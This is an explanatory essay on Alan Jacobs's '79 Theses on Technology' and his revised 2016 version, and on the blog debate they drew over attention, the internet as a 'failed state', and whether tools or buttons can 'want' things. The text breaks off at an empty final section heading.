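# Alan Jacobs's "79 Theses on Technology" and the responses they drew

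## What the theses are and how the exchange unfolded

"79 Theses on Technology" is a list of statements about digital life by the American literary scholar Alan Jacobs. He published it in spring 2015 on the Infernal Machine, a blog of *The Hedgehog Review*, the journal of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture at the University of Virginia. Most of the theses are a sentence or two long. They deal with what people attend to and why, how people talk to each other online, whether tools have any power of their own, and some older habits, such as writing by hand, that Jacobs thinks are worth keeping. He offered the theses for others to argue with, and seven people did so on the blog. Jacobs replied to two of them, and in winter 2016 he published a revised version with commentary in *The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society.

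Jacobs teaches in the honors program at Baylor University, a Baptist institution in Waco, Texas. He moved there in 2013 after twenty-nine years at Wheaton College, an evangelical school in Illinois. Baylor University's *Alan Jacobs, Ph.D* lists modern British literature, theology and the technologies of reading and writing among his interests. He has edited two of W. H. Auden's long poems, and he quotes Auden in theses 10 and 79.

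Jacobs's interest in technology goes back to the late 1990s, when he taught himself to code, according to a 2018 profile by his former student David J. Michael in the Jesuit magazine *America*. About ten years later, he noticed that he could no longer stay with a book for long. He changed his online habits, started Text Patterns, a blog on reading and technology, and in 2011 published *The Pleasures of Reading in an Age of Distraction*. *The Atlantic* hired him as a technology correspondent the same year. He is also an Anglican, and the theses contain a good deal of religious material, including two beatitudes and several theses about idols.

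### Why a disputation

A disputation was a formal debate and the most characteristic exercise of the medieval university. It took shape in Paris, Bologna and Oxford in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. One party stated a thesis in public, another answered with a counter-thesis, and arguments followed, usually with citations of Aristotle, Augustine or the Bible. Students had to show skill at disputation to earn a degree. Martin Luther's ninety-five theses of 1517 belong to the same genre, and Jacobs names Luther as his model. Chad Wellmon, who hosted the discussion on the blog, wrote in his introduction to Jacobs's theses that disputation demanded humility because the disputants had to treat truth as something they were still looking for.

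In *An Interview With Alan Jacobs* (McClay and Jacobs, 2015), Jacobs attributes the form to "a combination of humility and laziness." The humility was in admitting that nobody could know all the relevant fields well enough, including psychology, sociology, theology, computer science, interaction design, neuroscience and behavioral economics. The laziness was that he had neither the time nor the energy to support "all these ridiculous claims." Medieval theses came with arguments, but most of the 2015 theses don't, so anyone who wants to oppose one has to start by guessing at the case for it.

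A thesis without reasons is close to an aphorism, and Jacobs opened the 2016 version with the standard complaint about aphorisms. "The aphorist does not argue or explain, he asserts," Auden and the critic Louis Kronenberger wrote in *The Viking Book of Aphorisms* (1962). They called the genre aristocratic because a writer who merely asserts must think himself wiser than his readers. A friendlier tone would not have helped Jacobs, because they also thought the aphorist who adopts a folksy, "democratic" style a coward and a hypocrite, as E. J. Hutchinson recounts in The American Conservative's *Where Have All the Great Aphorists Gone?*. Jacobs kept the blunt style but tried to answer the complaint by asking for disagreement and correction and, in 2016, by putting commentary under each thesis, so that his voice became one of several.

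### The seventy-nine theses by number

The 2015 list has no headings, but it falls into groups.

Theses 1–16 are about attention. The first is "Everything begins with attention." Jacobs then asks what he must attend to, what he may attend to, and what he must refuse to attend to (2–4), and compares attention to money that people can invest well or badly (5–7). He objects to "mindfulness" as a cure for constant connection because it trains the mind without regard to what the mind is attending to (11–13). He wants instead an "attentional commons," a shared environment that people look after so that attention is possible (14).

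In theses 17–25, Jacobs turns to social media and the internet. He sees a fight there between "code fetishists," who want a rule for everything, and antinomians, who reject rules (17). He says neither side thinks about "intimacy gradients" (18). The term comes from the architect Christopher Alexander and describes a range of spaces, from a café's open terrace to its quiet back room, that lets people choose how exposed to be. In thesis 20 Jacobs calls the internet a failed state, and in the next few he looks for a better way to organize it.

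Theses 26–36 are about commentary, by which Jacobs means writing that responds closely to another text and treats it as worth sustained attention. He hopes digital media can restore commentary to the central place it had in premodern scholarship. Thesis 37 is a long quotation from the novelist Tom McCarthy about a world so full of signals that the idea of a skilled writer composing messages looks quaint.

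Theses 38–53 are about the supposed capacity of tools to act for themselves. Jacobs's main opponent here is Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* and the author of *What Technology Wants*. Thesis 42 is typical of the style: "Our current electronic technologies make competent servants, annoyingly capricious masters, and tragically incompetent gods." Jacobs contrasts Kelly's view with the "hacker" model, which holds that people with enough imagination and determination can bend tools to their will (49–51). In theses 54–61 he extends the argument to algorithms and machine intelligence. He complains that people talk about algorithms as if nobody had written them, and he doubts that the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, measures intelligence at all.

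Theses 62–70 cover handwriting, pleasure and disconnection. In 62, Jacobs says that the chief purpose of technology under capitalism is to make ordinary actions seem intolerable, though people once did them painlessly. His full response, in 63, is "Embrace the now intolerable." Theses 71–78 deal with online speech, including anonymity, missing humor and the Dunning-Kruger effect (the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their skill). The last thesis quotes Auden, who proposes replacing "What can I know?" with a question about what one is meant to know at this moment. This is very close to theses 2–4.

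### The order of events

Wellmon promised that he and his colleagues would take the theses three or four at a time and answer with counter-theses, but each contributor picked a theme instead. The Hedgehog Review's *79 Theses on Technology* collects eleven posts, including the theses. The interview appeared separately on the journal's website.

| Date in 2015 | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March | Jacobs holds a seminar at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture | The theses, including attention and embodiment |
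| 30 March | Chad Wellmon, "On Attention" | Attention and the will |
| 2 April | Jacobs replies to Wellmon | Attention and responsibility |
| 7 April | Ned O'Gorman, "On Things" | Whether things want |
| 8 April | Jacobs replies to O'Gorman | The same |
| 9 April | Andrew Piper, "No Comment" | Teaching commentary |
| 9 April | Interview with B. D. McClay | The form, Twitter, the failed state, handwriting |
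| 13 April | Julia Ticona, "The Hand That Holds the Smartphone" | The people who use the devices |
| 14 April | O'Gorman, "Things That Want" | Second reply to Jacobs |
| 16 April | L. M. Sacasas, "The Spectrum of Attention" | Kinds of attention |
| Afterwards | An unnamed guest, "Our Detachment From Technology" | Algorithms and the people who use them |
| Afterwards | John Durham Peters, "Of Techniques and 'Technology'" | Techniques in the plural |

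The journal's index puts Jacobs's name on the last post, but the piece is by Peters, a media historian.

Wellmon is a professor of German studies and history at the University of Virginia, according to The Hedgehog Review's *Chad Wellmon*. O'Gorman taught communication at the University of Illinois. Piper, a literary scholar at McGill University, runs a laboratory that uses computers to study texts. Ticona was working on a doctorate in sociology at Virginia and held a fellowship at the Institute. Sacasas directed the Center for the Study of Ethics and Technology and had written The Frailest Thing, a blog about technology, since 2009.

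Jacobs had justified the thesis form by citing the many disciplines he could not master, but the respondents came from a rather narrow range of fields. Of the contributors whose names are known, only Ticona came from a field on his list. No psychologist or neuroscientist answered the theses on attention. Most respondents were humanists, who were better placed to object to his concepts than to correct his facts.

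### How the 2016 version differs

In *Attending to Technology*, the 2016 version published in The New Atlantis, Jacobs follows nearly every thesis with commentary, much of it quotation. Under "Everything begins with attention," for example, he quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought that something in the soul hates true attention. He takes her to mean that people are partly responsible for what they fail to notice, and he asks whether he has the power to give or withhold his attention. The 2015 version had only the four-word thesis, and the added commentary lets readers see where it comes from and where Jacobs is unsure of it.

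He also cut the number of theses to fewer than fifty. He moved some of the old ones into the commentary, among them the line about servants, masters and gods, and dropped others, including "Embrace the now intolerable," the McCarthy quotation and the closing lines from Auden. The new theses include one on play as a form of attention and one that calls social media "bread and circuses without the bread." Near the end Jacobs added a thesis about a blind man's stick, an old philosophical example of a tool that seems to become part of its user. The last thesis is about "conviviality," the social critic Ivan Illich's word for a life in which people deal with each other and their surroundings freely and creatively. Jacobs also made small retreats, such as changing the complaint about technology "under capitalism" to one about "consumer technology."

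Of the people who had answered him on the blog, Jacobs quotes only O'Gorman. He restates O'Gorman's claim that buttons want someone to push them and disputes it again. The other quotations come mostly from books. Jacobs says he hopes at least to have made "a brief anthology of serious reflection on technology," and he notes that commentary and anthology were the two main genres of religious reading in the Buddhist and early Christian traditions. The revised text is therefore an example of what theses 26–36 recommend. But it only partly answers the complaint about aphorisms, because Jacobs often adds nothing to a thesis beyond a quotation from Weil or Auden, which lends it authority much as a line of Augustine did for a medieval disputant.

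### From failed state to ecosystem

Jacobs did argue for one thesis, and the argument led him to retract it. In thesis 20 he wrote that nobody can understand the internet without seeing its true condition: "The Internet is a failed state." A failed state is a country whose government can no longer keep order or provide basic services. Jacobs told McClay and his own readers that he took the phrase from an article by Sean Gallagher, an editor at the technology site Ars Technica.

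Gallagher had been more careful. The title of his article, *Why the Internet could be the next "failed state"*, is a forecast. Ferguson (2015) forwarded the article to a cryptography mailing list on 24 February. Gallagher compared the internet of 2015 to New York in the 1970s, where vice and hatred were everywhere, police of various sorts tried to contain them, and most people got by. He feared that it would become like Mogadishu in the 1990s, where warring factions wrecked basic services and only the richest could afford the security they needed to do business. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that he quoted its own Jason Healey, who had been warning security conferences that the internet could "start to look like Somalia."

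When McClay asked Jacobs for his reasons, they were quite different. He said the early internet was democratic and decentralized, and that well-funded interests had gradually undermined it. AOL had been the first company to try to rule the web and had failed, but Facebook looked to him more dangerous and more likely to last. "Failed state" is a strange name for too much power in a few hands, since Mogadishu's trouble was that nobody could govern.

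In the 2016 version he separated the two worries. "But the Internet is not a state; it is an ecosystem," he wrote, correcting what "some have suggested." He didn't mention that he had suggested it himself, more flatly than Gallagher. The internet proper, he argued, consists of software protocols, millions of miles of cable, and millions of routers that pass data between cables. All three must work, but they are spread so widely that the system can lose many of its parts. If someone cuts a cable, the routers send the data through others, perhaps by a longer route, and if a router fails, the protocols steer traffic around it. Only a catastrophe so large that nobody would care about connectivity could bring down the whole system.

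This redundancy does not address Gallagher's fear, which was for the people and businesses that use the network. Jacobs more or less concedes this. He finds all of Gallagher's scenarios "eminently possible" and disturbing, but says they would damage services built on the internet and not the internet itself. He is using "internet" more narrowly than Gallagher does. The narrower use helps with his own complaint, because it makes the companies the weak point. Google has its own redundant machinery, but it could still choose to close Gmail tomorrow, and no law would prevent it.

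Jacobs writes, "Facebook, by contrast, is a state — a Hobbesian state." Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people form a commonwealth by giving up the right to govern themselves to a single sovereign, who protects them in return. Jacobs writes that people who open a Facebook account hand over sovereignty over their family pictures and conversations and trust the company to keep them safe. The comparison is loose in that Hobbes's subjects bind themselves to one another and cannot simply leave, while a Facebook user makes an agreement with a company and can close the account. In the 2015 interview, Jacobs had even taken some comfort in knowing that teenagers hated the service. In 2016 he gave a reason to think leaving might be harder than it looks. Researchers had reported in 2012 that many Indonesians said they used Facebook but did not use the internet, and someone in that position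 has no obvious alternative.

His remedy stayed the same. Jacobs kept Thesis 22 nearly word for word, including its appeal to subsidiarity, the principle, prominent in Catholic social thought, that local bodies should do whatever they can do for themselves. He also kept its model, the Mondragon cooperatives, a group of worker-owned businesses that the priest José María Arizmendiarrieta started in the Basque country in the 1950s. Jacobs connects them with people who publish on their own websites, alone or in small groups. The proposal fits the new diagnosis better than the old one, because a cooperative is an alternative to a large company but would not have been much use in Mogadishu.

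## Attention as something we pay, give or have taken from us

The first sixteen of the 2015 theses form an argument, although Jacobs, in *79 theses on technology for disputation*, leaves the reader to supply several of the steps. In thesis 5 he denies that "paying" attention is a metaphor. He sees attending to something as an exchange "with uncertain returns," since a person who spends an hour on one thing gives up whatever else they could have done with it and learns only afterwards whether it was worth it. Attention is limited, though a person who looks after it can partly renew it (6), so people should be at least as careful with it as with money (7). Different things also call for different kinds of attention. Francis Bacon thought a reader should taste some books, swallow others and chew only a few (8), and Jacobs wants people to ask whether anything they meet calls for reading, looking,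 writing or silence (9).

Jacobs thinks mindfulness fails because it spares people "awkward questions" about where their attention goes. He will accept only a mindfulness that is "teleological through and through" (13), meaning directed to an end. In the 2016 version he names some ends (personal formation, service, love). He also cites the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who complained that people unplug for a day or a week so they can return to the same distractions with more energy.

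The least obvious step is thesis 14, where Jacobs says that healthy attention of any kind requires an "attentional commons." It isn't clear why one person's choice of what to attend to should depend on something shared. The term comes from the philosopher Matthew Crawford, whose reasoning Jacobs quotes in the 2016 version in The New Atlantis. Crawford complains that the public has sold its shared spaces to advertisers and lost silence, which he defines as "the condition of not being addressed." He argues that silence makes thinking possible as clean air makes breathing possible. Someone with excellent priorities may still be unable to act on them in a waiting room with a television in every corner.

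Jacobs thinks it will be hard to protect the commons in a culture that treats surveillance as the normal way of caring for people (15). His example in 2016 is the Meitiv family of Maryland, who were teaching their children, aged six and ten, to walk home from a mile away. The police picked the children up, and the parents faced neglect charges, which the authorities later dropped. Jacobs sees the parents' training as care and the state's demand for constant watching as a poor substitute. He also argues that if Simone Weil was right to call attention "the rarest and purest form of generosity," then surveillance is the opposite of attention (16). This inference is weaker than the example, because a guard at a bank of monitors is attending closely by any ordinary standard, and surveillance is the opposite of attention only if attention has to be a gift. Within a week, Jacobs himself was doubting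 that it has to be.

### Attention that nobody decides to pay

Chad Wellmon's response in The Hedgehog Review made Jacobs doubt this. Wellmon begins with the verbs in the theses, where people pay, refuse and invest attention as they might any other good. To Wellmon this suggests that attention is fungible, so that any unit can replace any other, and he imagines waking up each day with a hundred units to spend. Someone has to do the spending, so the theses must also assume a "sovereign self" in control of a general mental power, which works the same way on every object and gets stronger with exercise. Such a self will treat any outside claim on its attention as interference. Because it is supposed to be in control, it is also to blame for every lapse, which Wellmon calls "an impossible burden of self mastery."

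Wellmon grants that the economic picture of attention fits some tasks, since nobody can follow Twitter, read a book and write an article at the same time, but he offers four cases that it describes badly. His eleven-year-old son keeps asking about the Turing test while he is trying to write, and the interruption may be a chance to engage with something outside his own head. Bernini's sculpture in a Roman chapel shows Teresa of Ávila, the sixteenth-century Spanish nun, in an ecstasy of complete attention in which her will has given way. The first bud on a dogwood after an icy winter catches Wellmon's eye before he has decided to look at anything. The red notifications on his iPhone do the same, and he says that if he thinks of himself as master of his digital domain, he is going to hate himself.

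The premise about fungibility is shaky, because a thing can be scarce without being interchangeable. A household may be short of both flour and firewood, but neither can replace the other. Jacobs distinguishes forms of attention in thesis 9, as Wellmon acknowledges, though the comparison with money in thesis 7 makes Wellmon's reading a natural one.

Jacobs instead responded to the charge of sovereignty, on his blog at The New Atlantis. He said he had always been thinking of the Greek root of "economy," *oikonomos*, the steward of a household. A steward has limited stores and must decide who gets what, but he does not own the household and has to answer for his decisions. Jacobs sees this as the opposite of a sovereign self. He describes the steward's burden as difficult but not impossible.

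The steward also led Jacobs to correct Weil. Attention can be a gift, as when Bill Gates ignored the important guests at a memorial for Steve Jobs and sat in a corner talking about horses with Jobs's daughter. But it can also be a "just rendering," the payment of a debt. If Jacobs's son wants his attention while he is watching sports on television, the boy may have a right to it. Worshippers likewise say in the liturgy that giving thanks to God is "meet and right so to do."

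This deals well with Wellmon's son. When the boy interrupts, his father decides whether to put the essay down, and the idea of a debt explains better than generosity why he should. For Teresa, Jacobs appeals to her biography. Her ecstasies followed long practice of spiritual exercises, especially those of Francisco de Osuna and Peter of Alcántara, and she thought them a free gift of God, but one she had prepared herself to receive. Jacobs compares her to the few commuters who noticed when the violinist Joshua Bell posed as a busker in a Washington Metro station in 2007. He thinks they could hear how good Bell was because they had spent years listening to difficult music. He concedes that Teresa did not will the ecstasy itself and claims only that she prepared for it. That seems right, and it leaves his view closer to Wellmon's than it first appears.

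Jacobs doesn't discuss the dogwood. A gardener might have spotted the bud sooner than most people, but Wellmon mentions only a long winter, not any training. Jacobs could say at most that someone staring at a phone would have missed it.

The notifications are the hardest case, and he passes over them too. Nobody owes a notification anything or trains for years to be receptive to one. A steward can switch them off, but only beforehand. Wellmon has already looked by the time he can decide whether to, as the company that designed the red badge intended.

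L. M. Sacasas later gave an account that fits this case in *the pathologies of the attention* (2022). He borrows from the art historian Jonathan Crary the idea that industrial labor produced the inattention that employers then treated as a danger. Sacasas thinks businesses now follow the same pattern when they build surroundings that break up people's attention, treat the result as a disorder in the individual, and devise new ways to discipline it. When schools moved online during the pandemic, for example, some people saw an opportunity to sell software that monitors whether children are paying attention. On this view, Wellmon would be wrong to hate himself. Jacobs could have said something similar from thesis 14, since a notification is a clear case of being addressed without having asked for it. But in his reply he defended the steward and did not discuss the commons.

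### What the word covers

Two weeks later, Sacasas pointed out in The Hedgehog Review that Jacobs had never defined "attention", the word he and Wellmon were arguing about. People use it in at least two senses. One is intent focus on a single object, which the writer Nicholas Carr felt he was losing when his mind began to drift after two or three pages of a book. The other is openness to one's surroundings without a particular focus. Advocates of mindfulness usually mean the second, and Sacasas uses the distinction to defend them against theses 11–13. Clearing the mind may have a purpose after all if it makes focused attention possible. Jacobs's criticism would then apply only to people who clear their minds and go no further.

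Sacasas compares attention to a dance in which the same person both leads and follows. He cites the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that people must in some sense know what they are looking for, or they would not look, but must also not know it, or they would not need to look. If so, an ordinary act of noticing involves both deciding where to attend, as the steward does, and being surprised, as the man was by the dogwood.

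Sacasas then classifies attention along two axes. The first runs from bodily to mental attention. A hiker perceives a stone as something to step around, and does so without thinking, while a geologist may stop to study it. Both perceive the stone through years of practice, but the hiker's practice is mostly in her body and the geologist's mostly in his mind. The second axis runs from attention mediated by a tool to unmediated attention, though he grants that no attention is completely unmediated. He offers a typical figure for each combination.

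| | Mediated | Unmediated |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Musician | Dancer |
| Mental | Scientist | Philosopher |

A hiker with a walking stick can feel her way over the ground better than she could without one. The stick suits the task in a way that a garden hose would not. If she carries a smartphone instead, even with the camera off, she may start to see the landscape as a set of possible pictures, look up from the path toward the horizon, and stumble. Sacasas thinks it is at best partly true to say, as most people would, that the phone distracted her, because she is still paying attention, but of a different kind, and may notice a view that she would otherwise have walked past. He would ask what kind of attention the situation needs and whether the tool encourages it, which offers something like a method for answering thesis 9, which only posed a question.

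The two axes don't show whether we directed our attention ourselves or something else drew it. Sacasas makes this distinction in *Spectrum of Attention*, a longer version of the essay on The Frailest Thing, where he separates distractions "that we seek and those that seek us." But the hiker in his example chooses to look for pictures. If her phone buzzed and she stopped to read a message, the chart would class her attention as mental and mediated, just as it would if she had sat down to read a map, so it leaves out what bothered Wellmon about his notifications.

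Jacobs admired the scheme and wanted to complicate it. In a round-up of the responses at The New Atlantis, he quoted the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who distinguishes three kinds of information. Information *about* reality describes how things are, as a report does. Information *for* reality gives instructions for making or doing something, and Borgmann's example is a recipe. Information *as* reality takes the place of the thing itself. Most listeners would call a Bach cantata on a compact disc the music, rather than a report of it or a score for performing it. Jacobs asked, "What if different kinds of information elicit, or demand, different forms of attention?"

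He only had time to register the question, but it is a good one to put to Sacasas, because a phone can carry all three kinds. Suppose the hiker uses her phone to check the weather, follow instructions for pitching a tent and then watch a film. After checking the forecast she looks at the sky, and while following the instructions she looks at her hands, but the film gives her no reason to look at anything else. Knowing that a device mediates her attention doesn't tell us much unless we also know what is on the screen.

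### Whether practice on one thing helps with another

Wellmon took Jacobs to believe that attention is a single power, whatever its object, but Jacobs had not made up his mind. He had opened his seminar that March by asking whether people can build up attention on one thing and use it on another, and he told a story from Weil about the Curé d'Ars, a nineteenth-century French parish priest. The Curé struggled for years to learn Latin. Weil thought these efforts, useless in themselves, helped him in the confessional to see into people's souls behind their words and even their silences.

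When McClay and Jacobs discussed the story in April, McClay was inclined to believe it. He had no gift for mathematics, but working through proofs left him with a sense of order that lasted afterwards, though that is not exactly attention. Jacobs said he was "not at all sure" that attention transfers and brought up *The Karate Kid*, in which Mr. Miyagi makes the boy Daniel wax cars over and over. Daniel does it grudgingly and finds that his body has learned karate.

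The film is a poor analogy for the Curé's case. As Jacobs says, the chores turn out to be intrinsic to karate, so Daniel had been practicing it without knowing, whereas Latin grammar is no part of hearing confessions. Jacobs's examples against Wellmon are closer to the film, since Teresa prepared for prayer by praying and the commuters had learned to hear music by listening to it. Neither the film nor these examples require a general power of attention, so Jacobs could deny that he believes in one and still keep everything he says about discipline. He would have to give up Weil's larger claim, though, and he seems reluctant to. In the 2016 version he quotes her on the hour of failed geometry that brings "more light into the soul," and he doesn't repeat his doubts.

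Later examples have the same limit. *Attending to Silence* (Henry and Sacasas, 2021) describes an art historian who has students sit in front of one painting for three hours before they write about it. Some students noticed things only after the first hour, which is good evidence that patience helps people see more in a painting. But nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether this kind of practice also makes students better listeners.

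### Jigs, austerity and play

In the 2016 version, Jacobs replaced the claim that "paying" attention is not a metaphor with "Attention is both given and paid." The commentary quotes John Ames, the old minister who narrates Marilynne Robinson's novel *Gilead*. Ames remembers seeing a young man jump up and shake the rain from a branch over himself and a girl, and wishes he had paid more attention. For Jacobs, "give" expresses the freedom to attend or not, and "pay" expresses the cost of attention and the value of what we attend to. This is close to the idea of just rendering in his reply to Wellmon.

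Jacobs also added a case of captured attention from Dante's *Inferno*. The pilgrim is so absorbed in listening to two sinners insult each other that he does not realize it until Virgil rebukes him: "The wish to hear such things is base." Jacobs approves of the rebuke. The example is rather like Wellmon's notifications, but Jacobs puts the blame on the listener, which is the burden Wellmon had objected to.

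The idea of "jigs", which Jacobs borrows from Crawford, is more helpful. A jig is a device or procedure that guides a repeated action so that a worker need not think about it each time. It can also steer attention, as when a cook leaves a knife in a certain spot or a dieter keeps some foods out of sight. Jacobs adds his own examples, including a large batch of muesli, a template for a form letter and a script for repetitive programming. People who use jigs need less self-mastery because they have arranged things in advance. Turning off notifications would count as a jig. But a notification is also rather like a jig, because a company has put an attention-getting object where a person will see it, to keep that person on course for the company's purpose rather than their own.

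Jacobs calls the jig-maker's habit "attentional austerity" and admits that "austerity" is a troubling word. He takes it from Ivan Illich, who had found in Thomas Aquinas an austerity that excludes only enjoyments that distract from or destroy personal relationships. The point of saving attention is to have it for friends and for play, which is far from auditing it like a bank account. Jacobs now counts play among the essential forms of attention, and he quotes Auden's remark that a man of honor should be ready to die for the right to frivolity.

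He then shifts openly to another metaphor: "We are fed by what we attend to." The food metaphor works better than the money one. People need several kinds of food, and no amount of bread will make up for a lack of vitamin C, so Wellmon's complaint about interchangeable units no longer applies. The metaphor also lets Jacobs judge quality, since he can call a worthless book unhealthy as well as a bad bargain.

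### Whether attention is a resource at all

Jacobs kept the sentence that calls attention a partly renewable resource. Sacasas later rejected that idea, though he had once talked in much the same way. In The Frailest Thing's *attentional austerity* (2012), he told readers to be "misers with our attention." In The Convivial Society's *Attention, Austerity, Freedom* (2020), he defended austerity with the passage from Illich that Jacobs had used, but he described attention as a "penultimate good," valuable only for the higher goods it connects people to.

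Sacasas broke with the idea of attention as a resource in his 2021 essay "Your Attention Is Not a Resource." In the excerpt in (Roughly) Daily's *To pay attention, this is our endless and proper work*, he argues that calling attention a resource encourages people to treat it as a commodity. If attention is scarce, he writes, "a competitive attention economy flows inevitably from it." He concludes that people have exactly as much attention as they need at any moment, provided they know what it would be good for them to do.

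Sacasas, in *The Enclosure of the Human Psyche* (2024), uses this to criticize Crawford by name. The essay compares digital technology to the enclosure of common land in England, in which landowners took away villagers' customary rights to graze animals, cut peat and gather wood. Illich thought critics of enclosure had missed the deeper loss, which came when people began to see the land as a resource, no matter who profited. Crawford wants to protect an attentional commons and also says that "attention is a resource; a person has only so much of it." Jacobs holds both views too. Sacasas thinks that anyone who accepts the language of resources has already given up what a different way of life might be based on.

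Ever Not Quite's *If Your Attention Isn't a Resource, What Is It?* (2026) agrees with him. It argues that attention looks scarce only when people measure it against the amount of information competing for it. A reader objected in the comments that people have only so many waking hours, so even in an ideal world there might be more things worth attending to than time for them. The reader added that saying people have exactly enough assumes something like a benevolent cosmic order.

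The reader has the stronger argument. When Jacobs writes in 2016 that "no moment comes to us twice," he is talking about mortality, and that would be true even if advertising had never existed. Scarcity also doesn't inevitably lead to a market. Kidneys for transplant are scarce, and nearly every country forbids their sale. *The Commodification of Attention* (2025) treats attention as a scarce resource and argues that it is wrong to buy and sell it, two positions that Sacasas thinks are incompatible. Sacasas's own proviso, that people must know what it would be good to do, also leads back to thesis 2, where Jacobs asks what he must attend to.

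Sacasas has a stronger case when he worries that economic language narrows people's idea of attention. The Friends of Attention, a coalition of artists, activists and writers, give some of the history behind this narrowing in e-flux's *Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (2026). The military funded much twentieth-century research on attention, which measured how reliably people could watch dials and radar screens. By the 1930s, magazine companies were paying for similar work to learn what their readers' attention was worth to advertisers. The coalition says that people who worry about their "attention span" have inherited this idea of attention, and that recovering only that would be a "hollow victory." It does not claim that the science is wrong. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Jacobs, because his models of attention are older and include reading, prayer and listening to one's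 children.

Jacobs's view of the commons has changed more than his view of scarcity. In thesis 14, he wrote that healthy attention can happen only with a commons. In *the attention cottage* (2024), he pronounced the attentional commons dead and argued that nobody can rebuild it until people rebuild private and local places for attention. He proposed to begin with himself, in a chair with a book and a notebook and no screen in sight. If both claims were true, nobody could start rebuilding. The later claim is more believable, and Jacobs himself describes scholarly children of big, noisy families who taught themselves to read inside a "cone of silence," which counts against the earlier one.

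## Whether tools and algorithms can want, act or think

Jacobs thinks people should not say that technology wants things. Wellmon, for example, could easily have said that his phone wanted his attention when its red badge caught his eye before he had decided to look. Kevin Kelly does talk this way, and in theses 39–52 Jacobs answers the title of Kelly's book, *What Technology Wants*: "We want, with technology as our instrument" (40). Kelly says that technology wants to be loved. Jacobs replies that people already love their devices and lend them human traits to justify that love (39). He sees the same habit in theorists of the 1970s, who ascribed agency to language, and he calls both "evasions of the human" (41).

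Jacobs thinks people talk the way Kelly does to evade responsibility. He compares this way of talking to idolatry, in which worshippers credit an idol with power so that they don't have to answer for their own (44). He also calls it an "unerring symptom of akrasia" (52), the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. On this view, someone who can't stop checking Twitter would rather believe that Twitter controls them than admit to being weak.

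Kelly's claim is milder than the theses suggest. In the 2016 version in The New Atlantis, Jacobs quotes Kelly's observation that several people often arrive at an innovation at once, as if it "wanted to happen." Kelly added that this was "not a conscious agency" but something lower, like the tendencies of a bacterium, so he does not think that gadgets have feelings. Jacobs asks whether Kelly means anything more than favorable circumstances. The question is fair, because people who work on the same problem with the same parts will often find the same answer.

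### The button and the toy car

In The Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman objected that Jacobs is wrong to offer human agency as the answer to technology's moral problems, since people used that agency to build the hydrogen bomb. He describes a scene from *Operation Ivy*, a US Air Force film about the first test of such a bomb. Shortly before the detonation, the narrator asks the chief engineer whether anyone can still stop it. The engineer says they can simply push a button, but then "a lot of work goes down the drain." O'Gorman thinks earlier decisions become "sedimented in things," so whoever stands at the button has to choose among the options those decisions have left.

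O'Gorman also appeals to *The Book of Memory*, Mary Carruthers's study of memory in medieval culture. Carruthers writes that medieval readers looked for a text's intention in the work itself, its *res* (Latin for "thing"), and not in the author's mind. O'Gorman concludes that made things have their own meaning and power. "The button wants to be pushed; the trigger wants to be pulled," he writes, and they want it as much as he wants to go to bed, though perhaps in a different way. He says that anyone who thinks only creatures with a will can want things has accepted the assumption behind instrumentalism, that people choose freely and tools are passive.

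The film is an awkward source for this conclusion. Its button stops the test, and the engineer plainly hopes that nobody will push it.

Jacobs replied the next day, also in The Hedgehog Review, that O'Gorman could not mean what he had written. The button is a piece of plastic that closes a circuit, and it does not think "oh please push me." An identical one might start a toy car. Jacobs would agree if O'Gorman meant that somebody designed the button and put it where it is so that it "seems to be asking" for a particular use. But the wants then belong to the designers, and attributing them to the button hides those people.

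The toy car example shows that the want is not in the plastic. It doesn't show that the want is in the designer's head, because a factory could make both buttons without knowing where either would go. The buttons differ in where somebody installed them and in what the people nearby know and expect.

O'Gorman built his second reply in The Hedgehog Review around such differences. He argued that a thing has a "structure of intention." One part is its affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an object makes possible. A plate on a door allows pushing, a C-shaped bar allows pulling, and a knob allows either. The rest is the habits and talk surrounding the thing, which are strongest when people take them for granted.

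O'Gorman gave rhetorical, ontological and ethical grounds for calling this "wanting." Rhetorically, every culture speaks of its things as if they were alive, and he thinks the habit reflects how much those things matter, which people notice when the plumbing fails. Ontologically, he argues that the will is only one source of wanting. People have instincts and bodily desires that they never chose, pets want things, and nobody objects to the sentence "The plant wants water." Ethically, he thinks the word reminds people that things have an "active presence" in their lives that nobody can trace neatly to a designer. A trigger, for example, may attract people because of what guns mean in their culture, rather than because of anything a gunsmith designed.

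Jacobs had worried that such language leads to the "Borg Complex," the belief that resistance to technology is futile. O'Gorman answered that people can resist the power of things only once they have recognized it.

### The baseball and the satellite

L. M. Sacasas reviewed the exchange on The Frailest Thing and agreed with Jacobs about the word. He first corrected O'Gorman's use of Carruthers. The *res* in the passage is something like the idea that the words convey, before anyone has put it into language, so it is not the manuscript or any other material thing. O'Gorman could have found better support in the historian Caroline Bynum, whom Sacasas quotes. She thinks modern theorists are right to say that medieval objects had agency, though the agency they describe is "both too metaphorical and too literal."

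Sacasas doubted that ordinary speech does much to support O'Gorman. People rarely say that a phone wants charging, he thought, though he had heard someone assure a nervous passenger that the airplane "wants" to stay in the air. He may have underestimated how common this is, since a carpenter might well say that a board wants to split. His ontological objection is stronger. O'Gorman's examples of wanting without willing are all living things, and it is a leap from a thirsty plant to a clock that wants to tell the time. Sacasas said that wanting requires sentience, the capacity to feel. That would seem to exclude the plant, which he had just allowed might want water "in some sense," but it would still exclude the clock if the requirement were only life.

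Sacasas had felt what O'Gorman was describing. He once held a baseball indoors and felt a powerful urge to throw it, as though the ball wanted him to. Then he asked what a weather satellite in orbit wants. The language of wanting becomes less convincing the farther an object is from the body, which is easier to explain if the wanting belongs to the person than if it belongs to the object. Sacasas concluded that objects activate human wanting, partly by design and partly in ways nobody intended. He calls the unintended part "an unpredictable surplus of human intentionality."

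Sacasas's account improves on Jacobs's reply, which traced everything to the designers and so could not explain the trigger well. Sacasas can say that guns attract people in ways no gunsmith planned, but that only the people want anything.

### What still divides them

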